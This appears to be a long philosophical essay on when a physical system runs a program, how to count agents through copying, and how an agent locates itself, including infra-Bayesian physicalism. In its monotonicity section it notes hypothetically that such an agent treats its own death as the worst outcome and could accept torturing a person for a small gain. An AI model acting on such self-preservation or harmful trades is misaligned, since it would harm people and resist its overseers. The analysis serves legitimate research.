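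Wiggershaus prefers to let users decide whether a physical system counts as running a program. He builds on a theory that Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon proposed in 2014, in which a computer is a physical system that somebody uses to predict the result of an abstract computation. The user encodes the input in the system's physical state, lets the system change, and reads off the output. The user also decides which physical quantities matter, what they stand for and how much error is acceptable, so the same physical process can be a correct computation for one user and a mistake for another. In one of Wiggershaus's examples, a machine that economists built to model a national economy with water flowing through pipes can equally be used as a computer to solve certain differential equations.

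This gives a definite answer for the gate: it computes AND for an engineer who reads 5 volts as "true", and OR for a colleague who reads 0 volts as "true", although nothing inside it has changed. That seems acceptable for a gate but less so for an agent, because a controller could become a different agent when someone relabelled a diagram.

The earlier regress of observers also applies to users, because users are agents. If every agent were a computation that needed a user, each user would need another user. The user-based view is therefore more plausible as an account of artefacts than as a general theory of agents.

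A contributor to LessWrong offered a test that needs no user. Suppose a seismologist gives each earthquake sensor one score for when it goes off and another for when it doesn't, and adds up the scores. Without knowing it, she is using a statistical model called *naive Bayes*, in which a hidden cause affects several sensors whose errors are independent. In that model,

> log odds of an earthquake = prior log odds + the sum of the evidence from each sensor

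So we can check whether a device contains such a model by asking whether some function G of its output always equals a constant plus a separate contribution from each input:

> G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

The seismologist's procedure passes. But a device with two sensors that reports only whether they disagree follows the XOR law from the earlier discussion of information. The contributions for "both off" and "both on" must add up to the same total, and so must those for the two mixed cases. Adding these equations shows that G must give the same value for both outputs. The equation then has only trivial solutions, in which the output carries no evidence.

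This supports the claim that some systems objectively fit a given kind of model and others don't. But a reader noticed that constant functions satisfy the equation for any device. The contributor agreed that the test needs a further assumption to exclude them, but was unsure which one was right. The equation can also have several solutions, so a device may pass without containing any one model in particular. And because the test concerns only inputs and outputs, a printed table of answers would pass if the seismologist's procedure did. The contributor expected a good theory of natural levels of description to narrow the choice. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents within a physical world, is another attempt to specify which computations a world runs.

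### Whether software is a separate thing

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that software is "nothing more than the configuration of hardware", and that what it does depends on whatever interprets it. The paper rejects *computational dualism*, its name for the view that a program and the machine it runs on are two separate things, much as people once thought of mind and body. Talk of a program running "on" a machine suggests this view.

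Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours those with short programs. A program's length depends on the *universal machine* that runs it, an abstract computer that can run any program. If AIXI only makes predictions, changing the universal machine changes its number of errors by at most a constant. If it also acts, the choice of machine can matter much more, because an agent that starts with bad expectations may never try the actions that would correct them. Bennett cites earlier work showing that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only when the measure of intelligence uses the same universal machine as AIXI. He infers that claims about the performance of software alone are subjective.

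The AIXI result supports the claim about performance more than the claim about what software is, because a universal machine is an abstract object, not a piece of hardware. Bennett's stronger point is that two computers alike in every bit must be running the same software. But a running program could depend on the hardware in this way without being identical to it, as a statue may depend on its clay.

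"Configuration" is also ambiguous. If it means the particular charges on machine A's board, the controller ended when the engineer moved it. If it means a pattern that B's board can share, more than one machine can have the same software. Bennett partly avoids having to identify which thing the agent is, because his own theory describes goal-directed behaviour within an environment and doesn't set a boundary around an agent.

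One can reject dualism and still hold that intelligence is computation. In *Intelligence as Computation*, Brock (2024) argues that every computation is physically realised, whether in neurons or circuits, so no intelligence is disembodied.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds that software and hardware really are separate, at least in computers, and that this is one reason algorithms are not proper agents. Engineers keep the two apart so that one machine can run many programs. In a living cell they are inseparable, because genes code for the proteins that read the genes, and those proteins get their working shapes by physical folding that no gene specifies. Jaeger also argues that organisms make themselves and get goals from doing so, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from someone else. He thinks most physical processes don't compute anything,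 since a storm is not a computation even though a simulation of it is.

A cell's program can't simply move to another machine, but that doesn't show that a program which can move has no goals. That conclusion depends on Jaeger's requirement that an agent's goals originate in its own self-maintenance, which is close to the condition Barandiaran and colleagues set. Someone who ascribes goals based on what a system would do can accept everything Jaeger says about cells and still call the controller a simple agent.

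In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a computational agent needs some hardware but doesn't depend on any particular hardware, because its behaviour follows from its internal logic. They also argue that a computer's physical form doesn't influence its computations, since computers are *Turing machines*, the standard abstract model of step-by-step calculation.

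That is true of the abstract steps, but less true of a controller in a building. As Jaeger notes, a Turing machine has no clock that measures real time. On a slow enough processor, the heating program would go through the right steps but send its signal after the room had gone cold. The agent can therefore be independent of its hardware only within limits that its goal sets. Machines B and C may both be within those limits, but that doesn't settle whether they run one agent or two.

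## When two running programs are the same agent

Machines B and C run the heating program equally well, so anyone who identifies the agent with a computation has to say when two computations count as the same one. In the earlier notation, this means choosing the relation R that must hold between two stretches of execution for them to belong to the same agent.

### From the same run to the same function

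The obvious candidates, from strictest to loosest, are:

- **The same run:** a single execution.
- **The same text:** programs that match character for character.
- **The same algorithm:** programs that use the same method, however somebody has written it down.
- **The same function:** programs that give the same output for every input. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Algorithms, equivalence of* uses the term "functionally equivalent" for such pairs.

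A pair of small programs shows how these criteria disagree. Both find the largest whole number that divides two positive whole numbers x and y, and both go back to Euclid. One uses division:

```
repeat:
  let r be the remainder when x divides y
  if r = 0, output x and stop
  otherwise, replace y by x, and x by r
```

The other uses only subtraction:

```
repeat:
  if x < y, replace y by y - x
  otherwise, if y < x, replace x by x - y
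  otherwise, output x and stop
```

If x is 18 and y is 48, the division program goes through the pairs (18, 48), (12, 18) and (6, 12) and outputs 6. The subtraction program goes through (18, 48), (18, 30), (18, 12), (6, 12) and (6, 6), and also outputs 6.

| What we compare | Same run | Same text | Same algorithm | Same function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The division program on Monday and again on Tuesday | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
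| The division program and a copy with a comment added | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The division program and the subtraction program | No | No | Disputed | Yes |

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers identical text too strict a test of whether two programs are the same, because adding a comment changes the text. The paper considers computing the same function too loose a test. The controller illustrates the second point. Its log has no effect on the heater, so a version that kept no log would compute the same function. A version too slow to keep the room warm would also compute the same function.

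### Why nobody can always check

The loosest criterion also has a practical drawback, which is that no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs compute the same function. Suppose somebody had such a procedure. Take any program p and any input n, and write two more programs:

1. Program q ignores its own input, runs p on n, and outputs 0 if that run ever ends.
2. Program z outputs 0 immediately, whatever its input.

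The programs q and z compute the same function if p stops on n, but different functions if p runs forever, because q then never outputs anything. The procedure would therefore determine whether any given program stops on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. If a program could always predict whether a given program stops, we could write one that reads a program's text, predicts whether that program would stop on its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

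This limits what we can find out, but there may still be a fact about whether two programs compute the same function. On Greimann's reading of Quine, a criterion of identity has to be clear but needn't come with a procedure that decides every case. Some cases are also easy to decide. If two heating programs look only at the latest reading and always answer within a second, the engineer can compare their answers for every reading the thermometer can produce.

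### Whether "the same algorithm" names one relation

Many people would prefer to count two running programs as the same agent when they run the same algorithm, since this criterion ignores differences in comments but not in method. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of "the same algorithm". In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) give several arguments that no such definition exists.

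Competent people disagree about whether particular programs are the same algorithm. The subtraction program is slower than the division program, and a child who can't yet divide could follow it, which suggests that the two are different algorithms. But most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm". They usually mean the division version, although Euclid's own was closer to the subtraction version. The level of description also matters. On a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the programs disappears.

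One person may also need different answers for different purposes. A programmer may treat two programs as one algorithm on a large computer but not on a phone, where one of them needs too much memory. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from numbers to polynomials cares about the idea behind it and may ignore speed and memory. Blass and colleagues conclude that no single notion of sameness will suit every purpose.

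Even for one person with one purpose, sameness may not be transitive. Suppose a teacher sorts exam papers by dividing them into stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and merging the stacks in pairs. This method is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, yet enough small increases turn mergesort into insertion sort. If each method is the same as the next and sameness is transitive, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, which many people would deny.

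These arguments count against a single relation for all programs and purposes, but leave room for narrower ones. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as a class of essentially similar programs, but grants that deciding which programs are essentially similar is "really a subjective decision". *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines a relation for programs with a fixed number of input bits and a fixed number of output bits. This relation is meant to match our intuitions to a reasonable degree, a more modest aim than Shore's.

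Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance. It is based on general rules for rewriting programs, such as "add a comment", that never change what any program computes. A chain of such rules can connect two programs that compute the same function. Each chain's score is the length of the shortest description of its most complicated rule, and the distance between the programs is the lowest score of any chain connecting them.

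Doubrovinski proves that the distances between programs for any one function have no upper limit. If they had one, a finite set of rules would be enough to list every program that computes the function, and no procedure can produce such a list. We could try to keep every distance small by copying the subtraction program into the division program as a comment, one character at a time, and then flipping a switch that makes the comment the active part. But a rule that flips the switch in every program would change what many of them compute. A safe rule needs built-in information about which pairs of programs agree.

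With this distance, transitivity is no longer a problem, because a long chain of small steps counts as no larger than its largest step. This also means that the distance can stay small even when gradual changes add up to a large difference. For example, mergesort and insertion sort are close together if simple, safe rules can increase the teacher's stacks a little at a time. Somebody must also choose how close two programs must be to count as the same, and nobody can compute the distance in general.

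### One file, two continuations

None of the looser criteria works for agents. A stranger in another city might write the same heating program and start it with an empty log. Few people would say that the engineer's controller was now running there, or that it would continue there if she switched hers off. An agent may also persist through a change to its program. If the engineer corrects one line while the controller is running, or if a program learns and rewrites its own rules, we would normally say that the same agent has changed.

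A more promising candidate for R is *continuity*, in which a later stretch of execution gets its target, log and rules from an earlier one through a chain of causes. This resembles the psychological continuity that many philosophers consider sufficient for a person to persist. It also allows the controller to persist when it moves from A to B. But copying gives A's controller two continuations. It can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other, and their logs differ.

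Philosophers discuss the same problem for people under the name *fission*, often by imagining that surgeons transplant each half of one brain into a different body.

One reply is to add a non-branching condition, under which a later controller is the same as an earlier one only if it alone continues the earlier one. In the usual case, where both continuations start together, this gives three individuals, the original and two new ones. *Delayed Fission and Personal Identity* (2013) calls this the standard psychological view of persons. In *Non-branching personal persistence*, Gustafsson (2018) agrees that accounts based on continuity need a condition of this kind but finds earlier versions inadequate.

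The condition makes the controller's survival on B depend on what happens elsewhere. If the file had failed to load on C, the controller from A would have survived on B. Because it did load, that controller no longer exists, even though nothing on B is different. The delay makes this stranger, because B had been running for days before the engineer started C. Her action on C either ended the controller on B or meant that it had never been the one from A. We could give priority to whichever continuation starts first, which would make C's controller the new one, but that rule wouldn't help if she had started both at the same time.

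David Lewis held that there were two individuals all along. They share their stages on A but have separate ones afterwards, so they are never identical. The contradiction disappears because "the controller that ran on A" doesn't refer to just one thing.

This preserves the logic of identity, but it oddly implies that if the engineer later makes a hundred copies, a hundred controllers were already running on A on Monday, before anyone had decided to copy anything. Lewis answered that we usually count by what is present at the time. Someone crossing pavement shared by two roads crosses one road, and someone looking at machine A on Monday can likewise count one controller.

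The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that the original person's relation to each of the two later people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. That relation can't be identity, so identity is not what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* lists Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks among those who disagree. Lewis also disagreed. Sider, in *All the World's a Stage*, explains that Lewis took continuity to be the same relation that holds between stages of one person, so we never have to choose between caring about continuity and caring about identity.

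Parfit objected that continuity and identity can still differ. Suppose the controller on A has the goal of saving energy all winter, and soon after the copying the engineer switches B off but leaves C running until spring. On Lewis's view, both controllers had this goal while they shared their stages on A. Those stages have a continuation that lasts all winter, so both controllers had everything continuity can provide, yet one of them ended when B was switched off. A defender of Lewis could say that the shared goal was for at least one of them to last the winter, but this seems to concede that having a continuation is enough.

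Parfit's view also weakens the earlier argument that ascribing a long-term goal requires being able to identify the same agent later, because continuity may be enough. The engineer can use the target and log that C inherited from A in November to explain why C saves energy in March, without deciding whether C's controller is the same as A's. But she must decide how to count agents if she wants to know how many have the goal.

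### The same program but different processes

The British philosopher Peter Geach held that "x is the same as y" is incomplete until we add a noun, and that x and y can be the same F but different Gs. If he is right, the runs on B and C are the same program but different processes, and there is no further question of whether they are simply the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) distinguishes Geach's view from a weaker one that accepts both relative and absolute identity.

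Leibniz's law makes it difficult to claim that the runs on B and C are the same program but different processes. If the runs are identical because they are the same program, then whatever is true of one is true of the other. The run on B is the same process as itself, so the run on C must also be the same process as the run on B, which contradicts the claim.

A relativist can avoid the contradiction by saying that "is the same program as" obeys only a restricted form of Leibniz's law, as some relations in mathematics do. For example, two whole numbers are congruent modulo 3 if their difference is a multiple of 3. Then 2 and 11 are congruent, and adding 1 to each gives another congruent pair, but 2 is even and 11 is odd. Similarly, if two runs are the same program and one switches the heater on below 20 °C, so does the other, but their logs may differ.

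It is then unclear why we should call the relation identity rather than similarity. Geach discussed "surmen", where two men are the same surman if they have the same surname, but nobody thinks two men called Smith are one thing in any interesting sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that few people have tried to work out which restricted forms of the law would be strong enough for identity.

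Geach argued that a theory can express sameness only as far as its vocabulary allows. The monitoring tool that records only version and target temperature can't distinguish B from C, so for that tool they are the same. The standard reply is that in saying the tool misses a difference between B and C, we already count them as two things. We can also reinterpret the tool's records as about programs, of which there is only one. Frege's form of criterion does this without relative identity, by stating that the program of B is identical to the program of C while the runs are distinct.

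This last answer seems sufficient for programs and processes, because we have a separate noun for each and can say everything we need with them. Molto (2014), in *The Strong Theory of Relative Identity*, finds that neither the arguments for Geach's theory nor those against it succeed. Even if Geach is right, his theory doesn't settle whether B and C are the same agent. If each is the same agent as A, and this relation is transitive, then B and C are the same agent, despite being different processes.

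### One decision in two places

Decision theory offers a reason to accept that conclusion. Suppose an agent and an exact psychological copy of her sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, for the following payments:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Nothing for her, $1,001,000 for the copy |
| **She defects** | $1,001,000 for her, nothing for the copy | $1,000 each |

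According to *causal decision theory*, she should consider only what her act would cause. Her act can't affect the copy's, and whatever the copy does, she gets $1,000 more by defecting. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent facing a copy of herself should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The copy computes the same function, so if the function outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000. The decision belongs to the function, and every system that computes the function shares that decision.

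Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two people to calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other will too, even if they differ in design and neither affects the other. They call this *subjunctive dependence* and distinguish it from mere correlation. For example, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

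So on their account, shared decisions need more than correlation, but they don't need a single agent. The two people in the example have separate bank accounts, and each cares about her own payment. If they were one agent with one interest, there would be no dilemma, because defecting would gain nothing overall. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the theory to someone who predicts an agent's choice from an accurate mental model of her. The prediction and the choice depend on the same function, but nobody would say the predictor is the agent. Identity also has no degrees, while this dependence can be partial if the model is imperfect.

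Even the claim about shared decisions is open to doubt. If the function outputs "cooperate", it can no more output "defect" than 6288 + 1048 can equal 7337. The theory requires the agent to reason about what would follow from such impossibilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares say its main drawback is that it lacks a satisfactory account of how to do this. A causal decision theorist could say that her copy's choice is only good evidence about her own, because the two have a common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that two civilisations on opposite sides of the universe could discover arithmetic separately and build calculators that agree.

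Their theory also doesn't require the agent to *be* the function. They say they are agnostic about what computations are and speak of a shared function only to simplify the explanation. Others make the stronger claim that a person or an agent is the abstract computation that her brain or machine carries out. Some LessWrong contributors object that people on the forum assert this more often than they argue for it. The usual arguments are against souls, and they support the view that minds are physical, but a mind could be physical without being identical to any computation. A computational description of a brain leaves out most of its chemistry, and anyone who makes the stronger claim has to show that nothing essential is lost.

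The objection has less force against the claim that the controller is a computation, because engineers design circuits so that small physical differences don't affect the result. But Leibniz's law counts against identifying even the controller with a function. The function from readings to signals has no location and is the same whether or not anybody builds a machine to compute it, whereas the controller on B started on a particular day and the engineer can switch it off. Anyone who still identifies the agent with the function must say that she switches off only one instance of the agent, and that the instance, not the agent, keeps the room warm.

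## Finding an agent inside a description of the physical world

So far an outsider, such as the engineer, has decided which part of the world is the controller. An agent that forms its own theories of the world has to make this decision for itself. Suppose the engineer replaces the heating program with one that learns physics and eventually arrives at a perfect description of the building. The description covers every wire and memory cell in machines A, B and C, but nothing in it marks one of these machines as "me". Without that information the program can't work out which readings it will receive next, or which heater will respond to its signals.

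*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines *naturalized induction* as the problem of learning models of the world that include oneself. Much of the early work on it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

### An agent with fixed channels

The classical theory of ideal agents doesn't have to find an agent in a physical description, because whoever sets up the mathematics divides the world into an agent and an environment in advance. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation, and nothing else passes between the two. AIXI, the theoretical agent that favours short hypotheses, works this way. Researchers call such agents *Cartesian*, after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

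This division breaks down when the world can change the agent's internal workings. In every hypothesis that AIXI considers, another observation follows each action, so none describes a world in which AIXI's own hardware stops working. Such an agent might therefore see no harm in dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it. *Naturalized Induction*, an article on the Alignment Forum, lists this "anvil problem" among the open questions.

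Modification and copying cause similar problems. If the engineer edits the program's memory, she changes how it will choose, but under a Cartesian hypothesis the environment can change only what the agent observes. After she loads the saved file on both B and C, there are two streams of readings, but the theory allows for only one. The program could predict everything that will happen in the building and still have no rule for predicting whether its own next reading will be 18.4 °C or 16.9 °C.

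### Rules that connect physics to experience

A *bridge rule* connects an agent to a physical description by translating physical states into the agent's observations, and the agent's choices into physical states. For a program on machine A, half of the rule might be "if the thermometer's wire carries 1.84 volts, I observe 18.4 °C", and the other half "if I choose *on*, the heater's wire goes to 5 volts". An agent that is unsure of the rule can treat several versions as *bridge hypotheses* and update their probabilities as it learns.

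Observations may not settle which bridge is right. Suppose the thermometer readings fall whenever the program switches the heater on. The heater may cool the room, or it may warm the room and the thermometer may be wired in reverse. The first explanation combines strange physics with a simple bridge, and the second combines ordinary physics with a complicated bridge, but both predict the same readings.

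Damage to the agent makes the bridge rule harder to state. A reader of Rob Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014) asked whether the correct bridge changes when the agent loses a part, or whether it has to cover that case from the start, even though the agent may never check it. An agent that can die needs a bridge that covers physical states in which it observes nothing.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) models each interface in more detail. A camera, for instance, has an agent side, such as where the agent points it, and an environment side, such as an object blocking the view. This helps diagnose why an agent can't learn or control something, but the model assumes the division between the two sides is already known.

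In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel want to do without bridge rules. They object mainly that a rule that picks out one computer and translates its voltages probably takes longer to state than the laws of physics. A rule that picks out a random clump of dust in space would be about as long, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would be about as ready to believe that it is the dust as that it is a robot.

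An ideal learner may soon overcome this disadvantage. Solomonoff induction, the learning method behind AIXI, which Bensinger describes as the standard ideal of Cartesian reasoning, makes only a limited number of mistakes before it predicts as well as any rival with a short description. Kosoy and Appel argue that the disadvantage can be much larger for practical learners. If an agent has to guess a password of n binary digits and learns only whether each guess is right, the time it needs grows like 2ⁿ, so ten extra digits make the task about a thousand times longer.

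Their other complaints don't depend on learning speed:

- **Privilege:** "every pixel of my camera is black" is short to state as an observation, so adding "and then physics changes" barely lengthens a Cartesian hypothesis. The agent would have to take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera could break physics. In terms of particles, the same event takes an extremely long description.
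- **Origins:** a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count in favour of a theory such as evolution that the theory explains how the agent came to exist.
- **Simulations:** a hostile agent in some hypothetical universe could simulate the Cartesian agent's surroundings in a way that makes the bridge very short. The Cartesian agent might then become convinced that it lives in the simulation, and act as the hostile agent wants.

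### Starting from one's own source code

Kosoy and Appel replace the bridge rule with the agent's own source code, which the agent can know. If it knows which program it is, it can look for where in the world that program runs.

The agent is smaller than the universe, so it can't hold a complete description of the universe. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy says that she and her colleagues developed *infra-Bayesianism* for cases in which an agent can't assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions over what may be true, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian agent. It treats no distribution in the set as more likely than another, and it chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best.

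The theory then proceeds in four steps:

1. List the ways mathematics might turn out. Let an *answer table* be a list that gives an output for every program under consideration. The agent hasn't run all these programs, so for all it knows any of many tables could be the correct one.
2. Form a hypothesis, which is a joint belief about answer tables and physical states. For example, the agent may believe that a pocket calculator displays whatever the multiplication program outputs.
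3. Work out which programs the physical world runs. Kosoy and Appel call the operation that does this the *bridge transform*. Roughly, a program runs if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different.
4. Look for one's own program among them. The inputs on which it runs are the experiences that the agent may be having.

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Marcus Ogren (2025) illustrates the third step with 7 × 9. If the physical world is compatible only with tables that give 63, something in it has worked out the product. That could be a person, a calculator, or 63 objects laid out in a 7-by-9 grid. If the world is equally compatible with tables that give 16 or 42, nothing in it depends on the answer.

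Let y be the correct answer table, x the physical state, and α a set of tables that the physical world does not distinguish. Leaving probabilities aside, the bridge transform allows the combination (y, α, x) if y belongs to α and

> for every table y′ in α, the hypothesis allows y′ together with x

A program is running, according to α, if all the tables in α give the same output for it.

### One bit and one unknown output

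Suppose there is one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of one bit. The agent doesn't know the output and considers two hypotheses. On the *copying* hypothesis, the bit always matches the output. On the *constant* hypothesis, the bit is 0 whatever the output.

Suppose the output and the bit are both 0. If the program isn't running, α contains both possible outputs, so a hypothesis passes only if it also allows an output of 1 with a bit of 0. The constant hypothesis allows that combination, but the copying hypothesis doesn't. If the program is running, α contains only the output 0, and both hypotheses pass.

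| Hypothesis | Program not running, α = {0, 1} | Program running, α = {0} |
|---|---|---|
| The bit copies the output | Impossible | Possible |
| The bit is always 0 | Possible | Possible |

The transform can therefore show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this asymmetry because looking more closely at the world might always reveal a small feature that depends on the program.

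A bit can also depend on the output imperfectly. Suppose it is 1 with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0:

| | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last row adds up to 0.3, the share of the probability that stays the same whatever the program outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that this is the highest probability the agent can assign to the program not running.

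The calculation requires infra-Bayesian uncertainty about outputs. Suppose the agent instead gave each output a probability of exactly one half, and held the constant hypothesis. Replacing every output of 0 with 1 would make an output of 1 certain, which contradicts the agent's belief. Every program would then count as running, although nothing depends on any of them.

This test deals with some of the earlier difficulties about implementation. Putnam's rock no longer runs every automaton, because it would pass through the same states whatever an unrelated program's output turned out to be. Labels also matter less, because a bit that always shows the opposite of the output still depends on it, so the program still counts as running. However, the test is very permissive, and it implies that a grid of objects performs multiplication. Any output that the agent already knows also counts automatically,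 since it is the same in all the tables the agent still considers.

### Which program the agent is

A hypothesis can now imply that the universe contains no copies of the agent, one copy, or several. If the learning program runs on both B and C, the theory treats it as one program running on two inputs, the logs. It leaves open whether this is one agent or two, although the answer can affect what the agent should want. In Kosoy and Appel's version, a selfish agent with several copies cares only about the one that is best off, while Ogren's revision allows many other rules.

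The theory also has something close to a continuity requirement. When the agent considers what would follow from a choice, it counts a copy's choice as its own only if the agent's own program actually ran on everything the copy remembers. This excludes a copy that the engineer starts with an invented log. Kosoy and Appel impose the condition because an agent must be able to trust its memory in order to learn.

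If the hypothesis lets the agent derive one program's output from another's, the agent can leave out the derivable program and the theory will give the same results. Two programs with different texts therefore count as one computation once the agent knows that their outputs agree. Whether two programs count as the same thus depends partly on the agent's mathematical knowledge. This is perhaps unavoidable, since no procedure can always check whether two programs' outputs agree.

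The theory handles copying better than modification. An agent that starts by knowing its source code has no obvious way to keep track of itself when that code is rewritten, and Ogren notes that the formal guarantees require an uncorrupted memory. Kosoy and Appel prove that where a sharp boundary exists, the theory evaluates policies the same way the Cartesian theory does, provided nobody simulates the agent on inputs it never actually receives.

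### Other agents and the one that does the describing

To find other agents, the theory looks for running programs that pursue goals well. Let G be a program, and choose a measure of loss, which says how bad each outcome is, and a way of drawing policies at random. The program's score is

> g = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well as G's)

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, then g is 10. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing simple policies more often than complicated ones. A program that always signals "off" then scores low even for the goal of never heating, because many draws would match it. But a long, arbitrary table of signals scores high if we choose a goal that rewards exactly that table. This resembles the earlier proof that every system has some goal that fits it, so the definition of g must limit how complicated a goal we can ascribe.

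Kosoy has used the theory to answer the question of who an agent is an abstraction for. In her view, other agents are somewhat like rocks, since they too emerge from a more basic description of the universe, as programs with high g that the universe runs. But the bridge transform uses a belief to calculate which programs the universe runs, and someone has to hold that belief. We can't eliminate this *viewpoint agent*, even though its hypothesis needn't mention it and may even describe a universe without agents.

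That might make it subjective which programs run. Kosoy and Appel point out that if a hypothesis asserts a mathematical fact, the transform always counts that fact as present in the physical world. However, an agent that has learned the hypothesis is part of the world, so the fact is present in its memory. Anyone who knows that this agent reasons correctly should agree. Kosoy and Appel conclude that different agents may be able to agree on what runs, but they haven't proved this.

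If this view is right, the circularity is fairly harmless in ordinary cases, since the engineer and a colleague could start from different beliefs and both find the controller in the building. But the view still doesn't explain agency without presupposing an agent, because it takes the agent giving the explanation for granted and explains only the others.

### Why more computation always seems better

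The most serious objection is that such an agent's dislike of a program running makes no difference to its choices. Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Under the constant hypothesis, the program may or may not be running, and the agent plans for the worst case, so it counts a loss of 10. Under the copying hypothesis, the program certainly runs, so the loss is again 10. If the agent instead assigns the loss of 10 to the program *not* running, the loss is 10 under the constant hypothesis and 0 under the copying hypothesis, so it has a reason to make the bit copy the output.

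In general, the agent behaves as if running more programs could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. It implies that a selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never regard extra copies of itself as harmful. For an unselfish agent, no world could be worse than one in which everything it cares about is destroyed. Kosoy and Appel concede that people can easily imagine worse worlds. They raise the possibilities that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the theory is wrong, and that perhaps we should accept the principle.

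*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem isn't limited to the physicalist version. In its example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him, and each further copy of the same suffering adds less badness than the one before. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it supposes that countless copies of this person already suffer there and that one more adds very little badness. It doesn't assume that there are countless unobserved ice creams, because extra ice creams would be good, so it accepts the trade. A reply to the post pointed out that this argument also requires the assumption that any program may be running somewhere, which is the same asymmetry as in the toy case, where the transform never shows that a program isn't running.

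Ogren's revision, whose mathematics he credits to Kosoy, removes this asymmetry. Roughly, the *conservative* bridge transform keeps only the largest sets α, so a program counts as running only if the hypothesis requires it. Under the constant hypothesis, the program therefore isn't running, and the agent can prefer that it not run.

But if the agent keeps the constant hypothesis and learns that the output is 0, the hypothesis allows only that output. The largest α is then {0}, and the program counts as running even though the bit is still unrelated to it. In the original theory, a more informative belief never added possibilities of this kind. Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar way of avoiding monotonicity in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren regards the lack of a theory of learning for physicalist agents as the largest remaining gap. The theory can define what it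 means for an agent to find itself in a physical world, but nobody has yet shown that an agent could learn to do so efficiently.

### When the world-model changes

An agent may also replace the model in which it describes itself and its goals, and those goals may have no clear meaning in the new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

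The agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal entirely in terms of its observations, as AIXI does with its reward signal. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent usually care about the room, and the signal is only a stand-in for it. He proposes instead to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. If φ is the translation and U the old measure of how good each state is, the new measure is

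> U_new(state) = average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it

To find φ, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. For every action, translating a state into the other model, applying the action there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as applying the action directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A computer adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch.

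De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search sometimes got stuck on poorer answers, but the best result of ten runs was:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
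|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translation preserves the goal, since only the new right end gets a value of 1. It works less well for a goal of standing in the third cell. In the old corridor that cell was both third from the left and second from the right, but in the new one these are different cells. The translation gives cell 4 a value of 1 and cell 3 about one half, so it ranks "second from the right" above "third from the left", although the original goal did not distinguish between them.

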